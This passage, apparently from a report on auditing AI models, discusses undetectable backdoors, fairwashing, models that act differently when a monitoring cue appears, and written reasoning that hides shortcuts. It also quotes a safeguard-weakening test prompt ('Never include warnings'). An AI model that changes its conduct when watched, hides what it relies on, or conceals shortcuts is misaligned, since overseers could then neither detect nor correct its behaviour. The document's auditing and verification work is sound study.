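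"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that in some cases no efficient test can detect a hidden trigger that changes a model's answers. A test is efficient if its running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. If the tester can only send inputs to the model and read its answers, the result holds for any classifier, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. The tester cannot efficiently find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. If the tester can also inspect the weights and training data, the result covers only certain training methods for simple networks, and it assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as some lattice problems, are too hard to solve efficiently.

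*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the full-access result to a class of deep networks and to testers with unlimited computing power, although its triggers make very different inputs produce nearly the same output. Ordinary language models do not meet the restrictions on that class, such as a fixed random first layer.

A user may be able to disable a trigger without finding it. In one method from *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), the user asks the model about related inputs that each look random, instead of the input of interest, and calculates the answer from the replies. A trigger in the original input then has no effect. This works only if the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern, such as a nearly linear function, and those for hiring decisions and conversations probably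 don't.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can install a trigger only through the labels of the training examples. He proves that a defender with full access, and with as many labelled examples as the attacker used, can reconstruct the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. Training on those examples teaches the defender's model the rule, as it taught the attacker's. Kaneko does not explain how the defender would get the examples, so the result is more useful after somebody has discovered an attack than during an audit that has found nothing.

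These results concern cases where whoever trained the model deliberately hid its reliance on the forbidden input. If the model came to rely on the input by accident, nobody designed that reliance to escape tests, and a targeted search has a reasonable chance of finding it. An auditor who suspects the developer of hiding reliance cannot rule it out with more test prompts, and would need evidence about how the developer trained the model or a proof that covers every input.

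### When the prompts change

A test result can stop holding when people start using the model differently, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Suppose a monitoring cue changes compliance by ten points on coding tasks and has no effect on anything else. If coding tasks make up 5 percent of use, the average effect is half a point, which is within a two-point margin. If they grow to 30 percent, the average effect is three points, which exceeds the margin.

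When the mix of prompts changes, the claim no longer holds for the whole prompt population, but the estimate for each kind of prompt still does. If the auditor reported results by kind, anyone can reweight them to match the new mix, though the result is less precise. Only 100 of the original 2,000 pairs were coding tasks, so if all kinds have the same discordance rate, the reweighted result is about as precise as one from 860 new pairs, fewer than the 1,392 needed for a two-point margin. A kind of prompt that was not in the audit requires new pairs.

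Kaur points out that even a perfect test result establishes no upper limit on harm in real use without some assumption linking the test prompts to real ones. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how well the test sets represent real attacks.

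*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check whether a claim about a model's accuracy still holds for a new population when the right answers are unknown. The method uses signals such as the model's confidence to predict whether each answer is correct, then runs a non-inferiority test on the predicted accuracy with a stated margin. The verdict is either "suitable" or "inconclusive". The method assumes that the signals predict correctness equally well in the new population, which can't be checked without at least some labels. Testing for reliance on a forbidden input is easier because it doesn't require right answers. An auditor can take prompts from the new population and compare the outcomes with and without the cue.

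### When the model changes

New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* tested whether results last that long by repeating its audit of start-up funding decisions. Of the four models in the September 2025 audit, providers had retired two by September 2026, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, a version of GPT-4.1 with a date in its name, was still available under the same name but had a different pattern of biases (p = 0.005 for nine effects tested together). For example, its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations.

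No single effect changed significantly under the study's stricter test, but this does not show that the model was stable. Equivalence tests could rule out a change of 0.2 standard deviations for only five of the nine effects, and a change of 0.1 for none, though the tests for founders' origin had too little power to rule out a change that small. The study also cannot explain the change, because the 2025 data do not identify the model that produced the responses.

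Replacing a model can move a bias to a different outcome. With DeepSeek's old model, founders from elite universities were 7 percentage points more likely to get funding, and those who got it received about €30,000 more than other funded founders. With its successor, the gap in the chance of funding grew to 33 points but the gap in amounts shrank to about €9,000, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

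A passed test covers only the model version tested, so even a correct result does not apply to a new version. Users may get little warning of a change, because providers' stated notice periods range from none to six months. In both cases where the study could compare promised and actual notice, the provider had promised six months and gave three. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, but nothing in the responses indicated the change.

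Rerunning the audit shows whether the claim still holds. An audit of 2,000 pairs takes only 4,000 answers, so it makes sense to rerun it whenever the provider announces a change, and also on a schedule in case the provider makes a change without announcing it. The auditor should include new prompts, because the provider may have trained on the old ones.

It is harder to renew a claim by showing that an update made no difference. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) simulated audits that compared updated models with frozen originals on the same labelled records. How often the 95 percent intervals contained the true change depended on the method used to construct them. Ceross and Zhu warn that more conclusive results need not be more reliable.

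An auditor could instead try to approve a set of updates in advance. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) study when an auditor can identify every model in such a set that has the same gap in selection rates as the audited model. They prove that this is possible for any finite set but not for sets of unlimited complexity. Approval on this basis would not show that an updated model does not rely on the attribute, because two models can have the same gap even if only one of them uses it.

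### When the instructions change

A company can change how a model behaves without changing its weights by rewriting the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that accompany every request. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 points in hiring decisions after adding realistic details to a prompt. *Auditing a Moving Target* cites research in which telling a model to ignore discrimination-related content widened a racial gap. A company can also change the filters around a model, as Anthropic did in July 2026 when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights.

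If the model's instructions change, the old result still describes the model under the old instructions but no longer supports a claim about its present use. The auditor can check that claim by running the same pairs with the new instructions. A provider whose customers write their own system prompts cannot test them all, but could test a random sample. The rule of three then applies to system prompts instead of requests, so a model that passes under all 30 prompts in a sample could still fail under nearly 10 percent of the rest. Running more requests under each of the 30 prompts would make each result more reliable but would not lower that figure.

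### When users get a different model

*Fairwashing* means showing auditors fairer answers than users get. The company can send the auditor's requests to a different model or alter the answers, so the model does not need to recognize the test. The result may then be correct for the audited system but provide no evidence about the deployed one.

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor with access only to an interface the company controls cannot detect whether the company has altered its answers. The company can make the altered answers consistent with one another, so they look like those of a fair model. As evidence that this risk is real, they cite research that found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and what the public saw during European Parliament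 elections.

To detect altered answers, an auditor can compare the audit answers with a second source that the company does not control, such as what ordinary users see. The two sources need not match perfectly. In one experiment, the auditor guessed people's gender from their names and was right 94.2 percent of the time. Among 127 cross-checks, an honest company would therefore produce about 7 mismatches by accident, while one that had altered a tenth of the answers would produce about 19. With 127 cross-checks in a total budget of 750 queries, the auditor detected manipulation 70 percent of the time. The auditor must estimate the accuracy of the matching without the company's help, because a company that could make it look worse could pass off its alterations as ordinary errors.

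The null hypothesis in this test is that the company is honest, so passing it is weak evidence of honesty. If the auditor found 7 mismatches in 127 cross-checks, the upper 95 percent limit on the mismatch rate would be about 10 percent, so the company could still have altered about 5 percent of its answers. Those changes could hide a gap larger than a two-point margin. To support a claim of non-reliance, the auditor would also have to set a margin for the mismatch rate and collect enough cross-checks to show that the rate is within it.

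An auditor can also compare the model's answers with answers already known to be right. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) shows that this fails if the reference data are public, because the company can then choose answers that look both fair and accurate. Private data make it harder to hide a gap between groups. To hide a ten-point gap between two equally large groups, a company might change the answers for 10 percent of one group, which is 5 percent of all answers. If those answers had been right, its measured accuracy would fall by five points, which the auditor might notice. Hiding a two-point gap would lower accuracy by only one point, which could easily pass as normal variation.

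An auditor can also hide its questions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) uses cryptography to let an auditor read a company's answers to some questions from a large list without revealing which ones. The company can then no longer manipulate only the audited answers, but it knows the whole list and can still manipulate every answer. If the company supplies records instead of answers, the auditor can test whether the records' distribution looks altered. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) analyses such tests and describes the field as an arms race between faking compliance and detecting the deception.

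The most direct way to renew the evidence is to send the paired prompts through ordinary customer accounts, much as testers are sent to car dealerships, and to spread them out so that they do not look like an audit. If the deployed system passes at the agreed margin, the auditor does not have to rely on answers from the company's audit interface.

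## Withholding the input, formal proof and evidence from inside the model

An auditor who samples a model's behaviour can miss reliance that is rare or deliberately hidden. Some other kinds of evidence depend less on sampled outputs, or not at all. The simplest comes from withholding the forbidden input from the model.

### Withholding the input

If an input never reaches the model, changing it cannot change the output. This holds for every prompt, so the margin can be zero. An employer could rule out direct use of applicants' names by deleting the names before giving the applications to the model.

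The auditor still has to check the deletion, because a name may survive in an email address, a file name or a reference letter. The auditor can swap the name in each original application, put both versions through the deletion step and compare the resulting texts. If the texts are identical, the model cannot treat them differently, so the auditor does not need to run it. If 2,000 pairs all come out identical, the rule of three puts the leak rate below 0.15 percent with 95 percent confidence, and the average effect of the name cannot exceed the leak rate. Withholding works less well for monitoring cues, because nobody can list everything that might suggest to a model that it is being watched.

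The larger problem is that other inputs can act as proxies for the forbidden one. Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, warn that removing a protected attribute may be inadequate because inputs such as ZIP code can carry it. An invented example shows how much of a removed attribute's effect can return through proxies. Suppose a lender used to subtract ten points from the score of everyone in one of two equally large groups. The lender removes group membership from the data and trains a new model to reproduce the old scores from the remaining inputs. Five of these inputs, such as neighbourhood and school, each indicate the correct group 80 percent of the time. Their errors are independent within each group, and they are otherwise unrelated to the scores.

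A majority of the five inputs identifies an applicant's group correctly 94 percent of the time. The new model imitates the old scores most closely by subtracting ten points times the probability that the applicant belongs to the penalized group. An applicant loses almost exactly ten points if all five inputs point to that group, and eight if three do. The average penalty is about 9.0 points in the penalized group and 1.0 in the other, so about 8.1 points of the original ten-point gap remain, although the new model never sees the group. Real proxies overlap, so five of them would usually reveal less, but a real application contains many more than five.

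The model does not take the group as an input, so an auditor cannot reveal the problem by swapping the group. The auditor would have to change the proxies or compare outcomes between the groups.

### Searching for a counterexample

When the model receives the forbidden input, a proof has to cover every combination of inputs it could get. The usual approach is to search for a counterexample, meaning two combinations that differ only in the forbidden input and lead to different decisions. The search uses a *solver*, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of conditions or shows that none exist.

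Suppose a tiny network approves a loan when

max(0, *s* + 2*g* − 5) > 0,

where *s* is the applicant's savings and *g* is their group, either 0 or 1. Many neural networks consist of neurons of this kind, which are "on" when the sum is positive and "off" otherwise. The auditor gives the solver two copies of the network with the same *s*, setting *g* to 0 in the first and 1 in the second. If both neurons are on or both are off, the decisions agree. For only the second to be on, *s* must be above 3 and at most 5, so the solver might return *s* = 4, an applicant whom the network rejects in group 0 and approves in group 1. For only the first to be on, *s* would have to be above 5 and at most 3, which is impossible. If the network gave *g* a weight of zero, the solver would find no counterexample in any of the four cases, and that would prove that the group never matters.

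Each additional hidden neuron (one between the input and the output) doubles the number of cases for one copy of the network. Two copies have about a million cases when the network has 10 hidden neurons, and a 61-digit number of cases when it has 100. Solvers can rule out many cases at once, but not enough to keep up with this growth.

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) tested 25 small networks, with 9 to 300 hidden neurons, that predict income, credit risk or the response to a bank's marketing. One of the tools, PyCT, starts from a particular person and searches for a value of the protected attribute that changes the decision. The researchers compared PyCT with *Fairify* (2022), which uses two copies of the network, divides the possible inputs into regions and removes neurons that are always off within a region.

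PyCT found a violation in 23 of the 25 networks and Fairify in 19. In five networks only PyCT found one, and in one network only Fairify did. But Fairify was limited to 30 minutes per network, while PyCT's runs took between 33 seconds and 17 hours. Only 20 of PyCT's 23 successes took less than 30 minutes, and the two tools' times are not measured in quite the same way. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the tools complement each other than that PyCT is better.

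A search that starts from sampled cases can miss violations, as happened with a credit model with 10 hidden neurons. PyCT searched from 1,500 cases, which took 14.5 hours, and found no case in which the applicant's sex changed the decision. In its own evaluation, *Fairify* divided the same model's inputs into 201 regions, proved 199 free of violations and found a violation in each of the other two. These violations disprove the claim that sex never changes a decision, but the average effect on real applicants could still be negligible, since a solver may return a combination of inputs that no real applicant has.

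Proving fairness was much harder than finding violations. Huang and colleagues took five of the credit networks and set every weight on the protected attribute to zero, so anyone could tell from the weights that the attribute had no effect. Their two-copy tool, PyFair, proved this within 30 minutes for only two of the networks. It took 40 seconds for the one with 10 hidden neurons and 1,798 seconds for the one with 9. PyFair ran out of time on the other three, which have 50, 100 and 124 hidden neurons.

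### How large a network can be

Other tools calculate a range that must contain the network's output for a whole region of inputs, instead of checking cases one by one. If the ranges for both values of the protected attribute lie on the same side of the decision threshold, the region is fair. If the ranges are too wide to tell, the tool splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part.

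With this method, *FairQuant* (2024) analysed a network with 10,000 hidden neurons in 101 seconds. This appears to be the largest network in any fairness proof published up to late 2026. The network predicts reoffending from the COMPAS data. The tool proved that race makes no difference to the prediction for 97.59 percent of possible inputs and changes it for 2.40 percent.

This network has only six inputs, which makes the task far easier. On a network with 200 hidden neurons but 13 inputs, the same tool took eight minutes, proved fairness for 25 percent of possible combinations of input values and left the rest undecided. These percentages count every combination equally, so an auditor would have to weight the combinations by how common they are to learn what share of real people a proof covers.

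More recently, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, certified between 87 and 89 percent of a sample of census records on two networks, with 24 and 50 hidden neurons, in under a second per record. For an attribute with two values, an auditor could check each of these records by running the network twice. A proof is more useful when the other inputs may also vary a little. At the widest variation they tried, the certified share fell to 22 percent for one network and 27 percent for the other.

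Researchers can verify larger networks when the claim is about a single run, for example that small changes to a particular image do not change its label. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports output ranges for a network with 262,144 hidden neurons and 4,096 inputs, calculated using about 27 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor, or half as much on each of two. Calculating a range is not yet a proof, because the range may be too wide to settle the claim. The paper also reports a completed proof for a much deeper image classifier.

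A claim of non-reliance compares two runs of a model, and Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* why this is harder to verify than a claim about one run. Suppose a tool shows that each run's output lies between 0 and 10. These separate ranges allow the outputs to differ by 10, even if the true difference never exceeds 0.1. Fukuda and colleagues instead track the difference between the runs from layer to layer, and split the problem into cases by which run gives a neuron the higher value. Their method solved more problems than methods that split on individual neurons, but it can still fail to prove a true claim.

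*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this annual competition now supports a specification format that can describe several runs of the same network, which the old format could not. It also notes that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round, so a proof may not hold for the deployed network on inputs very close to a decision threshold.

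None of these methods can handle a language model, which has billions of weights and accepts almost any text. The method from Tumlin and colleagues does not yet support attention, which most language models use to relate words to one another. For a small model that makes decisions from a table, a developer may do better to make the model provably fair from the start. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) begins with a provably fair network and trains it in a way that keeps it provably fair for every input.

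### Certificates for a declared set of prompts

"Verification" sometimes means something weaker than a proof about every input. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021) sample a network's behaviour until they can bound, with high probability, the gap in outcomes between groups. Their guarantee allows a stated tolerance, such as ten percentage points, and covers group averages rather than pairs of inputs.

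Language models need this kind of statistical guarantee. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues that proofs from a model's weights do not scale to language models, and that outsiders cannot produce them when the weights are secret. Lumos is a programming language in which an auditor writes down a distribution of prompts. The program draws prompts from it independently, sends them to the model, has a judge label the answers and calculates a confidence interval for the share of good outcomes.

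One of the programs tests for gender bias. It builds an opening from instructions meant to weaken the model's safeguards and adds others at random, such as "Never include warnings." It asks the model to complete a sentence for a male engineer and the same sentence for a female engineer, and a classifier judges whether the two answers are equivalent. The program does this 1,000 times. If the answers matched in 990 cases, the auditor could say with 95 percent confidence that they match at least 98.2 percent of the time. A difference in either direction counts as a mismatch, so opposite differences do not cancel out, but some mismatches may come from the model's randomness rather than from the change of gender.

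The program draws each prompt independently, which avoids treating 20 variants of one template as 20 pieces of evidence. But the certificate covers only what the program can generate, here two sentences about engineers after a certain kind of opening. Results on a neighbouring set of prompts may be very different. In another experiment, Chaudhary and colleagues showed a model images from a driving simulator and asked whether a right turn was possible, which it always was. The interval for the share of correct answers ran from 78 to 88 percent in clear weather and from 3 to 10 percent in heavy rain.

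The result also depends on the judge. Chaudhary and colleagues treat improving the judge as a separate problem, but an auditor testing for reliance cannot, because a judge that misses differences makes the certificate understate the model's reliance on the forbidden input.

### Probes, erasure and ablation

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for the forbidden input in its *activations*, the numbers that its neurons pass to one another. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and predicts the input from the sum:

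prediction = sign(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations, and researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to examples.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. *It's How You Ask* found that a model can represent the gender of a name even when the name does not affect its answers.

A failed probe does not show that the information is absent, because the model may store it in a form that the probe cannot read. Suppose two activations, *u* and *v*, are each +1 or −1 equally often, and the forbidden input is present exactly when they are equal. Neither activation alone reveals anything about the input. A linear probe trained in the usual way would give both a weight of zero and guess at chance. Yet two neurons in the next layer can recover the input exactly, because

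max(0, *u* + *v*) + max(0, −*u* − *v*)

is 2 when the activations are equal and 0 when they differ.

A probe can also fail because the sample is too small. Ferrara trained probes to detect whether he had altered a model's internal computation and tested them on 48 examples. When he shuffled the labels, leaving nothing to learn, about one probe in 20 still scored 62.5 percent or more. With so few examples, a researcher could dismiss a real but weak signal as chance. A researcher who claims that a probe finds nothing needs a confidence interval and a margin for the probe too.

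*Concept erasure* tests whether the model uses what a probe finds. The researcher removes the probe's direction from the activations,

*h*′ = *h* − [(*w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)] *w*,

and checks whether the model's decisions change. If they don't, the model may not use the information, or it may have another copy. In the example with *u* and *v*, a linear method would find no direction to remove and would leave the information intact.

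If the decisions do change, the erased direction may also have carried something else, such as an applicant's occupation along with their gender. Erasure can also disturb the model generally, so researchers compare it with removing a random direction. The comparison is fair only if both disturb the model equally. Ferrara notes that a random change of the same size usually does less damage than a targeted one, which makes the targeted one seem to have a special effect. He therefore tried to make both changes affect the model's next-word probabilities equally. In one model the two effects were within about 1 percent of each other, but in another the random change had about 40 percent more effect.

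*Ablation* means switching off part of a network to see what changes. Monjezi and colleagues used a version of it to find the neurons responsible for discrimination. They first measured how much protected information a network uses for one person. For example, sex, race and age might have 16 combinations, which is 4 bits of information. If the network's outputs for these combinations fall into four groups of equal size, it uses 2 of the 4 bits.

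In a network that predicts income, switching off one neuron lowered this measure of discrimination by 19.6 percent, and forcing another to stay on lowered it by 17.6 percent. A simple repair based on these neurons lowered it by 20 percent and lowered accuracy by 3 percent. About four-fifths of the discrimination therefore remained after a repair that targeted the most influential neurons in the most sensitive layer.

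Ablation can miss reliance entirely when two parts of a network do the same job. Suppose two neurons, *a* and *b*, each equal 1 when a monitoring cue is present and 0 otherwise, and the cue lowers the model's willingness to comply by

3 × max(*a*, *b*).

Switching off *a* or *b* alone changes nothing because the other still equals 1, so a researcher has to switch off both to remove the effect. With 1,000 neurons, finding every such case would mean testing 499,500 pairs, and those tests would miss a function that might have three copies. Other parts of a network can also change what they do after an ablation and compensate for it. Ferrara cites research on this *Hydra effect* and warns that an intervention may have little effect on the output even when it changes a part that the model uses.

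For these reasons, internal evidence is better at locating reliance than at ruling it out. Researchers can also use a positive control here, by training a copy of the model to respond to the cue and checking whether an ablation removes that response. If it does, the method can find at least one form of reliance, though the real model may implement it differently.

### Explanations, self-reports and written reasoning

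Some methods explain a model's decision by making small changes to the input and recording which changes affect the decision most. A model that can distinguish these artificial inputs from real ones can defeat such methods by using race to decide about real people and applying a harmless rule to the artificial inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built such models in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), including one that predicted reoffending from race alone. The explanation methods often attributed the decisions to an irrelevant feature instead. An attribution of zero is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores an input when the developer has a reason to hide its use.

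An auditor can also ask a language model whether an input affected its answer, but the eight models Ferrara questioned could not report his alterations even though they contained the necessary information. In the two models he probed, a probe at the altered layer detected the alteration with 95.8 and 75.0 percent accuracy. Probes in later layers made no errors on the 48 test examples.

One model reported a change in 94.9 percent of altered runs, but also in 89.5 percent of unaltered ones. If the auditor asked only about altered runs, the model would seem excellent at detecting changes.

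As a positive control, Ferrara trained a copy of one model to report alterations, and it answered correctly in all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs. His method can therefore detect a strong ability to report, but it might miss a weak one. Because his alterations are artificial, the result does not directly show how well models can report reliance on race or a monitoring cue. It does show that auditors need to check a model's denials against cases where they know the answer.

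Ferrara cites research showing that the reasoning a model writes before answering can misreport the causes of its behaviour. Training can also change what the model mentions without removing the behaviour. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 40 of 100 tasks and mentions them in 30 of those. After the developer penalizes it whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, it takes shortcuts in 38 tasks but mentions them in only 8. An auditor who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a fall from 30 to 8, although the number of tasks with unmentioned shortcuts had tripled from 10 to 30. If a model writes that it is rejecting an applicant because of their race, that is a strong reason to suspect that it relies on race, but the absence of any mention of race is much weaker evidence that it does not.

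### Combining this evidence with an equivalence test

A partial proof can make an equivalence test much smaller. Suppose a solver proves that an attribute never matters in regions that contain 90 percent of real applicants. The auditor then has to sample only from the other 10 percent, where an effect of 20 points is equivalent to 2 points overall. If the overall discordance rate is 6.5 percent, all of the discordance must come from that tenth, where the rate is 65 percent. The required number of pairs falls from 1,392 to

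(1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.65 / 0.2² ≈ 139.

The auditor also needs good evidence for the 90 percent, which depends on who applies.

Probes can strengthen a passing result by testing whether the chatbot registered the monitoring cue at all. A probe that distinguishes the cue from an irrelevant sentence of similar length would show that information about the cue is present inside the model. It would not show that the model treated the cue as credible, and probes for evaluation awareness are still unreliable.

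A second kind of evidence adds less if it can fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a chatbot's reaction to a cue reaches the margin, which would make the chatbot unacceptable. The equivalence test passes 94 percent of acceptable chatbots and 5 percent of unacceptable ones. An internal check passes 90 percent of acceptable chatbots and 30 percent of unacceptable ones. Each set of prompts also has a 5 percent chance of leaving out the cue by mistake, and either method passes every chatbot tested on such a set. The table shows the probability that a chatbot is unacceptable after it has passed, assuming the two methods share no other cause of error.

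| Evidence | Probability that the chatbot is unacceptable |
|---|---|
| Equivalence test alone | 9.1% |
| With an internal check on the same prompts | 6.3% |
| With an internal check on separately written prompts | 3.6% |

Different checks can fail together even if they don't share prompts. An ablation study that uses the audit's judge to score the answers inherits the judge's errors. If a model detects that the whole audit is a test, its activations may also differ from those in ordinary use, so the internal check and the equivalence test could both miss the same behaviour. Checking that the input was withheld, or proving a claim from the weights, avoids these problems, but both methods depend on the developer deploying the system that the auditor examined. The equivalence test does too, unless the auditor runs it through ordinary customer accounts.
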